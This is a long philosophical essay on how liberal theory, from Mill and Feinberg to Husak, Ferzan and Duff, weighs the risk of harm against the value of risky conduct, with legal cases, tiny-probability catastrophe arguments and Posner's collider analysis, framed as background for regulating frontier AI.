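# How liberal theory weighs the risk of harm against the value of risky conduct, and what follows for frontier AI

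## The harm principle and why it needs a way to weigh risks

The harm principle is a view in political philosophy about when a state or society may force people to do things or to stop doing them. In its general form, it holds that preventing harm to others is a good reason for coercion. John Stuart Mill, the English philosopher who gave the principle its classic statement, held that it is the only good reason. Much of the debate since then has concerned conduct the principle would leave alone, such as private vice or choices that hurt only the chooser. But the principle is also hard to apply to conduct that puts other people at risk. Most activities that could injure someone else usually injure nobody, so the state needs some way of deciding which risks to allow.

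### Mill's principle and what it leaves open

In *On Liberty* (1859), Mill wrote that society may rightfully use power over its members against their will only "to prevent harm to others". A person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". He meant this to apply to both legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion.

In the last chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill warns against treating the harm principle as a complete test. Only "damage, or probability of damage, to the interests of others" can justify interference, he writes, but it does not follow "that therefore it always does justify such interference". His first example is competition. Anyone who wins a place in an overcrowded profession, or comes top in a competitive examination, gains from other people's disappointment. Society allows this because people are better off on the whole when they pursue their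 aims undeterred by such losses, and it intervenes only against fraud, treachery and force.

Mill's phrase "probability of damage" means that his principle covers risk as well as actual harm. The rest of the passage makes harm, or the risk of it, necessary but not sufficient for restraint. James Edwards, in *Harm Principles*, therefore classes Mill's version as a constraint, under which coercion is permissible only if its purpose is to prevent harm, and even then other conditions apply.

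Mill offers a procedure instead of a threshold. Once someone's conduct damages the interests of others, he writes, "society has jurisdiction over it", and whether interference would serve the general welfare "becomes open to discussion". C. L. Ten, in the Victorian Web's *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, points out that for Mill the calculation of welfare begins only after someone has shown the conduct to be harmful. Vincent Blasi (2024), in *Is John Stuart Mill's On Liberty Obsolete?*, finds the same two steps in Mill's treatment of ordinary speech, which society may limit if it harms others and if the limit would advance the general welfare. Mill exempts "thought and discussion" from this test. He also gives two reasons not to interfere even when someone has done harm. People may behave better when left to their own discretion, and trying to control them may cause worse evils than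 it prevents.

These are sensible headings for an argument, but they don't specify any amounts. Mill comes closest to a threshold in the fourth chapter, where he says that conduct leaves the province of liberty when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage". A policeman who is drunk on duty crosses that line, but a man who is simply drunk does not. Mill thinks society should bear the inconvenience of "merely contingent" harm, which breaches no specific duty and hurts no particular person, for the sake of freedom. But "definite" seems to depend more on whether one can identify a duty or a victim than on how likely the damage is, so the test doesn't help with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing somebody.

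### Banning every risk, or waiting for the harm

The harm principle needs a way to weigh risks because many ordinary activities can cause harm. A driver who obeys every rule still exposes pedestrians to some chance of death. Surgeons sometimes kill patients they meant to cure. A dam puts everyone downstream at risk of a flood that good engineering makes unlikely but cannot rule out. If any risk of harm were enough for a ban, the state would have to forbid all three. Banning surgery and dams would also leave people in danger, since patients may die without operations and rivers flood without dams.

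The opposite rule, under which the state waits until someone has suffered harm, is no better. The state could not act against a drunk driver who happened to get home without hitting anyone. A contractor pouring bad concrete into the dam could carry on until the wall gave way, and a lawsuit would come too late for the people who drowned. Mill also rejected waiting, writing that a public authority that sees someone evidently preparing a crime need not "look on inactive until the crime is committed".

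In *The Nature and Justifiability of Nonconsummate Offenses* (1995), the philosopher of law Douglas Husak discusses "nonconsummate" offences, which forbid conduct that does not cause harm every time someone engages in it. Examples include attempted theft, conspiracy and possessing burglar's tools. If the harm principle required actual harm, every such law would be illegitimate, which Husak calls absurd. The principle therefore has to cover conduct that risks harming others as well as conduct that harms them. Some recent writers state it this way, including Collis Tahzib in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*.

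Extending the harm principle to conduct that risks harm lets the state interfere in choices the principle was meant to protect. People who drop out of school, for example, are arguably more likely to victimise others than those who stay, so dropping out "risks harm". Husak argues that almost anything that anyone might reasonably object to could qualify in the same way. Mill had noticed the danger more than a century earlier. He observed that almost every part of a person's legitimate freedom could be represented, "and fairly too", as making some offence easier to commit, so he thought the state's power to prevent crime was far more open to abuse than its power to punish it.

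The usual way to limit how much risky conduct the harm principle covers is to include only unreasonable risks. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who did most to develop Mill's principle, wrote in *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales* (1978) of preventing "harm or the unreasonable risk of harm". That is surely right, but it leaves open what makes a risk unreasonable. Husak gives the example of driving on the New Jersey Turnpike. If 60 miles per hour is an unreasonable risk and 55 a reasonable one, that can only be because someone has balanced the interests of drivers against those of their possible victims, and the answer would change if cars became much safer. The right not to be battered doesn't depend on such balancing, so the attacker's enjoyment doesn't count against it.

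Husak concludes that a theory of rights can explain why the law forbids battery but cannot explain laws against risk. He grants that one could coherently reply that people have a right against unreasonable risk, whose content varies with the circumstances. But defining that right still requires weighing the risk of harm against the value of the conduct.

Mill weighs harms against benefits in his own examples, though he doesn't call it balancing. If people bought poisons only to commit murder, he wrote, the state could rightly ban them. But people also want them for innocent and useful purposes, and restricting one use restricts the other. Mill therefore compares how much each possible restraint would burden the honest buyer. A warning label is no burden, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the product is poisonous. A register of sales, with the buyer's name and stated purpose,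 is a small burden and makes misuse much harder to hide. Requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale goes too far, because it would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get.

His other well-known case is a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. Mill says a bystander with no time to warn him may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge might fail but is not certain to, the bystander should warn him and then let him go, since only he can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. A warning is enough here because the risk is his own. The people who decide to build the dam put others at risk of drowning, so the decision cannot be left to their judgement.

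### Feinberg's definition of harm

Feinberg (1984), in *Harm to Others*, set out to turn Mill's principle into something a legislator could use. His version is more modest than Mill's. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law* quotes it, preventing harm to others is always a good reason for a criminal prohibition, provided that the prohibition would be effective and that probably no equally effective means would do less damage to other values. Feinberg also accepts the prevention of serious offence as a reason. He does not treat harm prevention as always conclusive, and noted in 1978 that preventing a minor harm may not justify the social burdens of state intervention.

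Feinberg also defined harm, which Mill never did. In *Harm to Others* the word covers "only setbacks of interests that are wrongs", as Husak quotes it. Someone's interests, the things in which that person has a stake, must be set back, and the person must also have been wronged. Losing a fair competition sets back the loser's interests but doesn't wrong the loser, so it isn't a harm in this sense. Immoral conduct that leaves nobody worse off isn't a harm either, even if it wrongs someone. The definition also excludes natural disasters. Feinberg remarks in an essay on harm and interests that an earthquake does enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but that only human beings can "invade" an interest.

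Critics complain that defining harm in terms of interests explains one unclear word by another. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's interests consist in pleasure, in getting what one wants, or in a list of things that are good for people whether they want them or not. The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that settling this could be as hard as settling the dispute over the harm principle itself. Joseph Raz, another leading defender of a harm principle, instead defines harming people as diminishing their prospects. The disagreement matters a good deal for claims of moral corruption but much less for death and maiming, which count as harms on any of these accounts.

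Applying the definition to risky conduct raises a harder problem. Suppose a careful driver, at a lawful speed, kills a child who has run into the road. The child's interests have suffered about the worst setback there is. But whether the driver wronged the child depends on whether driving there, at that speed, was a reasonable risk to take, which is what the weighing was supposed to decide. The solution is to measure the possible setback and its likelihood first, then weigh them against the reasons for the conduct, and use the result to decide whether the conduct is wrong.

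### Mediating maxims and the things to be weighed

Feinberg calls the rules for this weighing "mediating maxims". They guide a legislator in applying the harm principle when drafting a statute. The best known is the old legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, which means that whoever consents suffers no wrong. Richard Arneson discusses it in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*. The maxim explains why surgery is the easiest of the three everyday cases, since the patient has agreed to the risk, unlike the pedestrian and the family living below the dam.

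In a note to the 1978 essay, Feinberg described two kinds of harm that bear directly on risk, among several that he thought needed special handling. "Aggregative" harms come from activities such as drinking alcohol or owning a gun, where most instances do no harm but general permission raises the total harm. "Accumulative" harms come from activities such as pollution, which do no harm until enough people engage in them. In both cases a blanket ban would also prohibit harmless and beneficial acts. Licensing is the obvious middle course for aggregative harms, though Feinberg warned that it often has severe difficulties. Husak reports that for pollution Feinberg favoured an agency that could grant, withhold and suspend licences.

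The maxims that concern risk in general weigh the size of a risk against the social value of the conduct that creates it. The *size of the risk*, which Feinberg calls the "magnitude of the risk", combines *gravity*, or how bad a harm would be if it happened, with *probability*, or how likely it is to happen. Feinberg holds that the graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify restraint. *Social value* is the good that the conduct does for the actor and for others, and the more of it there is, the larger the risks it can justify. Social value counts for less if a safer route would yield the same good, so the *necessity of the risk* matters too.

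The interest in liberty counts separately, even when the conduct achieves little. A pointless Sunday drive has little social value, but a law against it would still take something from the driver. Mill wrote that "all restraint, *quâ* restraint, is an evil", and Feinberg tried to say how large an evil it is. A law closes some options and may open others, and options differ in what he calls fecundity, the number of further options they make possible. On his account, curfews for minors close more and better options than they open, so only an interest other than liberty could justify them.

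*Restraint* here means any coercive limit on conduct, from disclosure duties and liability for damage to licensing, delay and prohibition. Feinberg said he was writing only about criminal law, but in a later reply to a critic, cited by Husak, he suggested that his real subject might be state coercion in general, and that the choice between criminal and civil law depends on practical matters such as enforcement costs. The wider scope matters because a risk too small to justify a ban may still justify a label or a register, as Mill argued for poisons.

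This balance is unusually hard to strike for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Critics fear harms as severe as mass death and human extinction, while developers promise benefits including cures and scientific discoveries on a very large scale, and both would come from the same work of building more capable systems. Restricting that work would therefore limit the dangerous and the useful results together, as Mill saw with poisons, but with far more at stake on each side.

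## How graver harms lower the probability needed for restraint

The fifth chapter of Feinberg's *Harm to Others* sets out the rule that the graver a harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify restraint, and the more probable it is, the less grave it needs to be. The greater the risk, the less reasonable it is to run it. Under these rules, a town may close a footbridge that has only a small chance of collapsing under a crowd. It may also stop a builder from blasting that will almost certainly crack the neighbours' windows, even if it will do nothing worse.

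Later theorists of criminal law have adopted this sliding scale with little change. Andrew Simester and Andreas von Hirsch build it into a three-step test in *Crimes, Harms, and Wrongs* (2011), which Ferzan reviews in *Prevention, Wrongdoing, and the Harm Principle's Breaking Point* (2013). The legislator first considers how grave and how likely the eventual harm is, then weighs that against the social value of the conduct and the loss of liberty. Finally, the legislator checks for side-constraints, such as privacy and free expression, which can rule out a criminal law whatever the result of the weighing.

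Feinberg's weighing starts from a presumption in favour of liberty. That puts the burden of proof on those who want to coerce (Johnson, Ndlovu and colleagues, 2024, *Coercive public health policies need context-specific ethical justifications*). An official who wants to close the footbridge must show that it might collapse, and the people who use it don't have to show that it is safe.

### Multiplying gravity by probability

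The rules don't specify how gravity and probability combine. The simplest approach is to multiply them, so that an activity with a probability *p* of causing a harm of gravity *g* has an *expected harm* of *p* × *g*. The state should then restrain the activity whenever *p* × *g* is greater than *c*, the value of the benefits and liberty lost through the restraint. The probability needed for restraint is *c* / *g*, so a harm twice as grave needs only half the probability.

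Suppose someone plans a fireworks display that has a 1 in 10 chance of killing all ten people who live next door. Someone else plans an experiment with a toxic gas that has a 1 in 10 million chance of killing everyone in a city of 10 million. The expected harm is one death in each case (1/10 × 10 for the display and 1/10,000,000 × 10,000,000 for the experiment). If the two activities are equally valuable and stopping them would be equally burdensome, then on the multiplication reading the state should treat them alike.

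There is a decent argument for doing so. Suppose a state permits 1,000 such displays and 1,000 such experiments every year. The displays will kill about 1,000 people a year. The experiments will almost always kill nobody, but about once in 10,000 years one of them will kill 10 million people, which also averages 1,000 deaths a year. A state that spent more to prevent an expected death from gas than from fireworks would, on average, save fewer lives for its money.

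Still, I doubt many people would want the same restraint in both cases, and they could give reasons on either side. Each neighbour faces a 1 in 10 chance of death, while each resident of the city faces a chance of 1 in 10 million, which is less than people accept on all but short car journeys. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death, and setting off fireworks with a 1 in 10 chance of killing each neighbour would surely qualify. It is much harder to say that the experimenter has wronged any particular resident to the same degree.

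However, losing a whole city is worse than a million separate accidents that kill ten people each. After an ordinary accident, the survivors still have hospitals, courts and relatives to turn to, and the town can change its rules before the next display. The multiplication reading can account for this by giving the loss of the city greater gravity than 10 million separate deaths, but it can't account for the neighbours' complaint as easily, because *p* × *g* is the same however thinly the risk is spread. Equal expected deaths therefore don't show that two activities warrant equal restraint, and the comparison is harder still when the possible loss is human extinction.

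### Ranking risks without a threshold

Feinberg's own rules are weaker than the multiplication reading. They are *ordinal*, meaning that they put risks in order without measuring them. If two activities are equally valuable and threaten equally grave harms, the state has more reason to restrain the one that is likelier to cause harm. A state that bans something because it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of blinding a bystander can't consistently permit something no more valuable that has the same chance of killing one. But the rules don't rank the fireworks against the gas, because the fireworks are likelier to cause harm while the harm from the gas would be graver.

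Feinberg's rules also leave open how fast the required probability should fall as the harm gets graver, so legislatures can all follow them and still disagree about what to ban. Suppose several legislatures agree that a 1 in 10 chance of ten deaths is just enough to justify a ban. The gas would kill a million times as many people, so a legislature that goes by expected harm will lower the required probability a millionfold, to 1 in 10 million. A more permissive legislature might lower it only a thousandfold, to 1 in 10,000, and allow the experiment. A very cautious one might lower it to 1 in 10 trillion, and would then ban the experiment even if the gas were a thousand times less likely to escape.

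Feinberg seems to have deliberately left the exact weighting open. *The Collapse of the Harm Principle* (Harcourt, 1999) quotes a passage from *Harm to Others* on conflicts between interests, where Feinberg calls it "impossible to prepare a detailed manual" giving the exact weight of every human interest, discounted by mathematical improbabilities. He says legislators have to use their "own fallible judgment rather than spurious formulas". He does tell them to consider how vital an interest is to the person who has it, how far other private and public interests reinforce it, and its inherent moral quality. None of these has a unit of measurement, so legislators can't multiply them by a probability.

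People who accept the sliding scale can therefore disagree about almost any actual restriction. The authorities who imposed lockdowns and quarantines during the COVID-19 pandemic appealed to harm to others, and a deadlier or more infectious virus strengthened their case. But *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic* points out that the harm principle does not specify "what level of liberty restriction is justified for what level of risk". Johnson and colleagues discuss the harder example of healthy people who carry drug-resistant bacteria. The state might require doctors to report these carriers. It might also bar them from certain jobs, restrict their travel or even compel them to accept treatment. The sliding scale favours stronger measures against more dangerous strains, but it doesn't determine how likely a nurse must be to infect a patient before the state may bar her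 from working.

The threshold must at least vary with the kind of restraint, because restraints also cause harm. Edwards lists the harms that come from making something a crime. Prison damages prisoners and their families, and a criminal record can ruin someone's chances of work even without a sentence. People may also give up lawful activities that resemble the crime because they fear prosecution.

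### The sliding scale in two free speech cases

In *Dennis v. United States* (1951), the US Supreme Court used a version of the sliding scale to uphold the prison sentences of Eugene Dennis and ten other leaders of the American Communist Party. Prosecutors had charged them under the Smith Act of 1940 with conspiring to teach and advocate the violent overthrow of the government and to organise a party that would do so. The charges did not include attempting a revolution.

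Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for four of the eight justices who took part, adopted a test from Learned Hand, the appeals judge who had upheld the convictions. Under this test, courts should ask whether "the gravity of the 'evil,' discounted by its improbability" justifies the interference with free speech needed to avoid the danger. Hand had earlier proposed a similar formula for negligence. The test is very close to Feinberg's rule, though it predates *Harm to Others* by more than thirty years.

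The discount for improbability had very little effect on the decision. Vinson called the protection of government against armed attack "the ultimate value of any society", which put the gravity of the harm about as high as it can go. He declined to make "success or probability of success" the test, reasoning that even a doomed uprising does damage. It does, but much less than the loss of the government. His opinion therefore weighed the harm of a successful revolution without requiring proof that one was likely. He did cite the party's discipline and Communist uprisings abroad as evidence of danger. Justice William O. Douglas, one of two dissenters, replied that the prosecution had not shown the defendants teaching sabotage or assassination. They had taught from books by Marx, Lenin and Stalin, and Douglas thought American Communists had almost no following.

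After the decision, prosecutors charged more than a hundred other Communists under the Smith Act. The Court limited these prosecutions in *Yates v. United States* (1957), which distinguished urging people to act from teaching a doctrine in the abstract. It went further in *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, had told a rally that there might have to be "some revengeance taken" if the government continued to suppress white people. An Ohio court convicted him of advocating violence as a means of political reform, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction. It held that a state may punish advocacy of force or lawbreaking only when the speech is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to produce it.

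The tests in *Dennis* and *Brandenburg* differ, although the Court in *Brandenburg* cited *Dennis* as though the two decisions agreed. Under *Dennis*, a grave enough evil can justify restricting speech almost regardless of how improbable the evil is. *Brandenburg* requires that lawless action be both likely and imminent, however grave the harm. It therefore protects a call for revolution some day as fully as a call for mass trespass some day.

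The time limit makes most sense for speech. Justice Louis Brandeis had explained in *Whitney v. California* (1927) that if there is time to expose falsehoods by discussion, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence." Mill had similarly argued that newspapers should be free to print the opinion that corn dealers starve the poor, but that the state may punish someone who delivers it to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house. The mob may attack before anyone can answer the speaker.

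Argument cannot repair a cracked dam, though. Engineers may find the crack years before the wall would give way, and if the state waited until collapse was imminent, it would have no time to lower the reservoir. Even a 1 in 100 chance of flooding the valley would be ample reason to order repairs. For physical dangers like this, Feinberg's rule looks right and the *Brandenburg* test looks much too permissive.

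The sliding scale gives a sensible answer only if the gravity and the probability belong to the same event. *Dennis* got this wrong, and a regulator could make the same mistake about the dam by citing the death toll from a total collapse alongside the probability of a minor leak. Officials are also poor judges of threats to their own power. This bias is worst when they prosecute political opponents, but a government could also exaggerate a physical danger to silence a critic or favour a friendly firm.

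### Whether the scale still limits the state

*Dennis* revives Husak's worry that almost any conduct can be said to risk harm. If a small chance of a grave harm is enough for restraint, the harm principle may no longer protect any conduct. Harcourt argues that something like this had happened by the 1990s. People who wanted to restrict drinking, pornography or loitering had stopped calling them immoral and begun calling them harmful. In November 1998, fourteen Chicago neighbourhoods voted to shut their bars and liquor stores, and the mayor, Richard Daley, said the issue was "quality of life", not prohibition. Rudolph Giuliani, then mayor of New York, defended a crackdown on minor disorder by placing graffiti and murder on "the same continuum".

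The argument about graffiti uses the sliding scale, whether or not Giuliani thought of it that way. Murder is so grave that even a slight increase in its probability could outweigh anyone's interest in spraying a wall. Harcourt concludes that the harm principle is "collapsing under the weight of its own success". It could once rule out restricting whole categories of conduct because they were harmless, but once both sides of a dispute can point to some non-trivial harm, it provides no way to decide which harm matters more.

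One reply to Harcourt is to demand better evidence. If graffiti doesn't lead to murder, the argument fails, and Harcourt's own reanalysis of an influential study of disorder and crime cast doubt on the link. He doesn't think this rescues the harm principle, because most human activities cause some harm, and people need other values to decide which harms count. Feinberg (1986) partly concedes this in *Harm to Self*. He writes that his maxims stop the principle from being vacuous, but that with them it "loses all semblance of factual simplicity and normative neutrality". Harcourt is right that gravity and probability alone can't settle these disputes, but requiring people to show that a harm is real and reasonably likely would still defeat many of the claims he describes.

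Ferzan traces the problem to the fear of harm itself. Legislatures increasingly punish people for what they, or somebody else, might do later, and she thinks the harm principle has "stretched itself to the breaking point" to allow it. Her main example is laws against possessing burglar's tools. Keeping a crowbar in a cupboard hurts nobody. If the state considers only whether banning crowbars would prevent some burglaries, the owner's liberty is just one more interest to balance, and a serious enough crime wave will outweigh it.

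Simester and von Hirsch try to prevent this by requiring that the conduct be wrongful as well as risky. Where the harm depends on another person's choice, they ask whether it is fair to *impute* that choice to the defendant, or hold the defendant responsible for it. They think it is fair if the defendant urged the crime, advised on it or supplied something whose core function is to do harm. Selling a military flamethrower meets this test, but selling a car or merely setting an example that others might copy does not. The requirement excludes many remote risks on principle, however grave the possible harm.

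But it would not have helped Eugene Dennis, since advocating a crime is one of the things that make imputation fair. Only the separate side-constraint for free expression could have protected him. Ferzan also thinks the test lets too many people off. She borrows an example from the philosopher Michael Moore, in which someone sends a jogger across Central Park at night to buy cigarettes. The sender has not encouraged or equipped any attacker, but has still exposed the jogger to danger for a trivial reason. She thinks the question should be whether the risk was unjustified, and answering it means going back to gravity, probability and the reasons for acting. She admits that she has "only relocated the question".

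Duff and Marshall (2015), in *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation*, distinguish two principles that most writers treat as one. Under the *harmful conduct principle*, the state has good reason to criminalise conduct that wrongfully causes harm or creates a danger of it. Under the *harm prevention principle*, the state has good reason to act whenever this would efficiently prevent harm, even if some of the conduct it restricts is harmless.

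Drink-driving shows how the harmful conduct principle differs from the harm prevention principle. A driver who is unfit to drive is dangerous, even on an empty road. But many countries also punish anyone whose blood alcohol is above a fixed limit, and a few of those drivers may know from tests that they can still drive safely. Their conduct isn't dangerous, so the harmful conduct principle gives no reason to punish them, but the harm prevention principle does give a reason for the limit. Duff and Marshall imagine a state that begins by urging people to drive safely. Some drivers ignore the advice, others don't know what it requires, and many overrate their own skill. The state then turns to fixed rules, which it can justify if they reduce harm without placing an unreasonable burden on drivers. Finally, it asks whether breaking the rules should be a crime. Duff and Marshall think there is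 good reason to make it one, because citizens ought to obey legitimate rules made for everyone's safety.

The same sliding scale applies to setting the alcohol limit for drivers. Husak would require that more than half of those who break such a rule cause harm or create an unjustified risk. Duff and Marshall think a legislature might accept a lower proportion, depending on the harms it hopes to prevent and how far a strict limit would intrude on liberty. Road deaths are a grave harm and staying sober before driving is a modest sacrifice, so the state may set the limit low even if that means catching quite a few safe drivers.

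This account convincingly explains how the state can justify rules against small risks, but it does little to limit those rules. Duff and Marshall argue that the safe driver does wrong by disobeying a legitimate rule. That wrong exists only once the state has made the rule, so it can't guide the choice of which rules to make. Limits on the rules must therefore come from the earlier stage, when the legislature asks whether a rule would really reduce harm and whether the burden is reasonable. A ban on crowbars would probably fail at that stage, since it would inconvenience every carpenter and a burglar could use something else.

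Ferzan doubts that a good reason for a rule is always a good reason to punish everyone who breaks it. In her view, a driver who runs a red light at noon, with clear views and nobody in sight, has done no wrong, and she would look for ways to exempt such people once the facts are known. She reasons similarly about a man who buys burglar's tools intending to use them. Until he has put someone at risk he can still change his mind, so punishing him would mean punishing him for what he is predicted to do. Duff, writing alone, answers that a would-be murderer's weapon is already dangerous in ways its owner can't fully control. Ferzan would still let the state stop the would-be burglar as soon as he acts on his plan, for the same reason that people may defend themselves against an attacker before the blow lands.

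## Very small chances of catastrophe

Under Feinberg's rules, the graver a harm is, the less probable it must be to justify restraint, and the rules set no minimum probability. This causes no trouble in the case of a cracked dam, because the number of people living downstream limits the possible harm. Human extinction is so much graver that the rules might justify banning an activity over a one-in-a-billion chance of causing it, and almost any activity could have a chance that small.

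Take an amateur radio club that beams greetings into space. A worried neighbour tells the government that hostile aliens might hear them and destroy humanity. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, so a cautious official puts the chance at one in a billion. With about 8 billion people alive, the expected harm is eight deaths (1/1,000,000,000 × 8,000,000,000), and few hobbies are worth eight lives. The case for closing the club rests on four premises:

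1. The graver a possible harm is, the less probable it needs to be to justify restraint, and no probability above zero is too small to count.
2. Human extinction is vastly graver than the harms that governments ordinarily regulate.
3. For almost any activity, someone can describe a way it might lead to extinction, and nobody can show that the probability is zero.
4. The value of the activity, and of the liberty to engage in it, is small by comparison.

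If all four are true, the state has sufficient reason to ban almost anything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a similar argument in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). An unarmed mugger offers Pascal a fantastic reward tomorrow in return for his wallet today, and whenever Pascal thinks the reward is too unlikely to justify the trade, the mugger promises more. The neighbour can also raise the stakes, by counting future generations. If extinction would also prevent a trillion future lives, closing the club saves another thousand lives in expectation.

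### Which premise to reject

The simplest reply is to ignore probabilities below some cut-off, as regulators already do for ordinary dangers. Hansson (2004) reports in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that the most common proposals for a negligible risk of death are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and that hardly anyone proposes a limit above 1 in 10,000. The risk from the radio club is well below these limits.

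But people devised those limits for risks that kill individuals separately. A 1 in 1,000,000 chance that everyone dies has an expected harm of 8,000 deaths, which no regulator would call negligible. If the cut-off has to be lower for extinction than for a single death, then it depends on the size of the harm, just as the sliding scale does. A cut-off also gives people a reason to divide risks into smaller ones. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000,000, and 1,000 laboratories each run an experiment with a 1 in 2,000,000 chance of starting a pandemic that kills everyone. A regulator who looks at one laboratory at a time will ignore them all, though together they create about a 1 in 2,000 chance of such a pandemic. The regulator could assess them as a group, but the cut-off doesn't specify which activities to group.

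Robert Nozick, the libertarian philosopher, raised a different objection, which Hansson takes up. If a tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates rights, then no harm is too small to count, and it would be odd for that tradition to say that some probabilities of harm are. Hansson grants that a small chance of a large harm needn't be treated like a small harm. Still, a theory of rights doesn't specify a probability threshold, so anyone who sets one has to justify it on other grounds.

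A fairer official might keep the one-in-a-billion story but also consider how the club could prevent a catastrophe. A member might one day use the same equipment to help divert an asteroid. Nobody can show that the probability of that is zero either, so the ban also carries a chance of extinction. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a similar objection to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require governments to act against any possible danger. Since doing nothing and taking any precaution are both dangerous, the principle, taken literally, forbids everything.

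This removes an unfairness in the neighbour's argument, which counted speculative harms but not speculative benefits, but it doesn't produce a decision. The two stories cancel out only if they are equally probable. Even a tiny difference in probability, multiplied by 8 billion lives, could outweigh anything the official knows about the club, so the outcome would depend on who was better at inventing stories.

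It seems better for officials to give no weight to a story about extinction until somebody can set out the steps that would lead to it and offer some evidence for them. The engineer who reports a crack in the dam can do this, but the neighbour can't. This rule also fits Feinberg's presumption in favour of liberty.

Hansson thinks it would be irrational, and probably immoral, to ignore every sign of danger that falls short of scientific proof. A government may restrict a chemical if relevant but incomplete evidence suggests it is poisonous, even before toxicologists would put the claim in a textbook, as long as scientists have judged the evidence carefully. Hansson draws a comparison with a man who has checked a revolver and says he knows it is empty. If someone then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse.

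The drawback is that people sometimes don't know the mechanism of harm until the harm is done. In 1954 American weapons designers expected Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll, to release the energy of about 6 million tons of TNT. It released 15 million, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would add almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Nobody could have given evidence beforehand for a reaction that the designers had overlooked. A sensible regulator would therefore allow for surprises, but only when an activity is both powerful and new.

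### Accepting the result

Some philosophers think the neighbour's reasoning is better than it looks. They use the term *fanaticism* for the view that a tiny chance of something good enough is worth more than any modest good one could have for certain. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show how hard this view is to avoid. In their example, God gives a dying person a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one with a 99.9 per cent chance of ten years, then offers a hundred years at a very slightly lower chance, and so on. Every trade looks sensible, since the prize grows tenfold and the chance barely falls. After 50,000 trades the prize is an unimaginably long life, but the chance of getting it is less than 1 in a billion trillion, and the person almost certainly dies that night.

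Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects has at least one of three unattractive features. A *reckless* theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a tiny chance of a big enough gain. A *timid* theory permits passing up a gain of any size to avoid a tiny increase in risk. A *non-transitive* theory allows A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Ignoring probabilities below a cut-off leads to timidity, because a trade that slightly lowers the chance of winning, from just above the cut-off to just below it, is then unacceptable however large the prize.

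Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) argues for accepting the reckless option. It points out that someone who rejects this option may have to let a decision depend on how well life went in distant galaxies or ancient civilisations that the decision cannot affect. Schwitzgebel's *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) replies that people are free to stop using decision theory when it gives absurd results for huge values, as they managed without it for most of history. That is reasonable in everyday life, but a regulator would still need to know when the theory is no longer reliable.

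A legislature has another option, because Beckstead and Thomas ask which prospects are better, while Feinberg asks when some people may coerce others. A legislator could concede that closing the radio club has the higher expected value and still think its members are owed a reason they can examine and dispute. A legislator who left the club open on those grounds would knowingly choose the worse prospect for everybody. That is uncomfortable, but no stranger than refusing to convict a defendant who is probably guilty.

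### Posner's collider

In *Catastrophe* (2004), the judge Richard Posner worked through the case of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), built at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island to smash atomic nuclei together. Before it opened in 2000, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical kind of matter that could convert whatever it touched, and eventually the whole Earth, into more of itself.

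Posner assumed that the collider would cost $600 million to build and $130 million a year to run, and would yield benefits worth $250 million a year for ten years. Discounting future sums at 3 per cent a year, he calculated a net benefit of about $400 million. He then put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, which he thought very conservative, and assumed a 1 in 10 million chance of a strangelet disaster each year. This adds an expected cost of $60 million a year, or about $500 million over the decade, which turns the net benefit into a net loss of about $100 million.

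The result depends heavily on the inputs. Three physicists, Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, had argued that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying stars at any noticeable rate. They concluded that the risk was at most 1 in 50 million over ten years. On Posner's figures, that is an expected cost of only about $1.2 million a year, and the collider easily passes the cost-benefit test. But his figure of $600 trillion for human extinction values each of the 6 billion people then alive at only $100,000. At $5 million each, which is closer to the value American regulators were using, the expected cost goes back up to $60 million a year, even at the physicists' upper limit.

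Posner was right that someone should have done a cost-benefit analysis before the collider opened. But the physicists' argument from cosmic rays did more to settle whether the collider was safe, because it gave others evidence they could check about the physical mechanism of the feared catastrophe.

### Extinction, irreversibility and Sunstein's case for precaution

Posner's price for extinction raises the question of whether extinction is worse than the deaths it involves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because survivors could rebuild and humanity might last for another billion years. He thought most people would take the opposite view.

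The harm principle makes it difficult to use that argument. People who never exist have no interests to set back, so extinction doesn't harm them in Feinberg's sense. A legislator could still count the loss of future generations as a great evil, but would need a justification other than the harm principle for preventing it. Part of the loss falls on people alive now, many of whom care about children, institutions or research they hope will outlast them. Feinberg thought that such interests could be set back even after a person's death. Extinction is therefore also worse than 8 billion separate deaths on his account, though by far less than Parfit believed.

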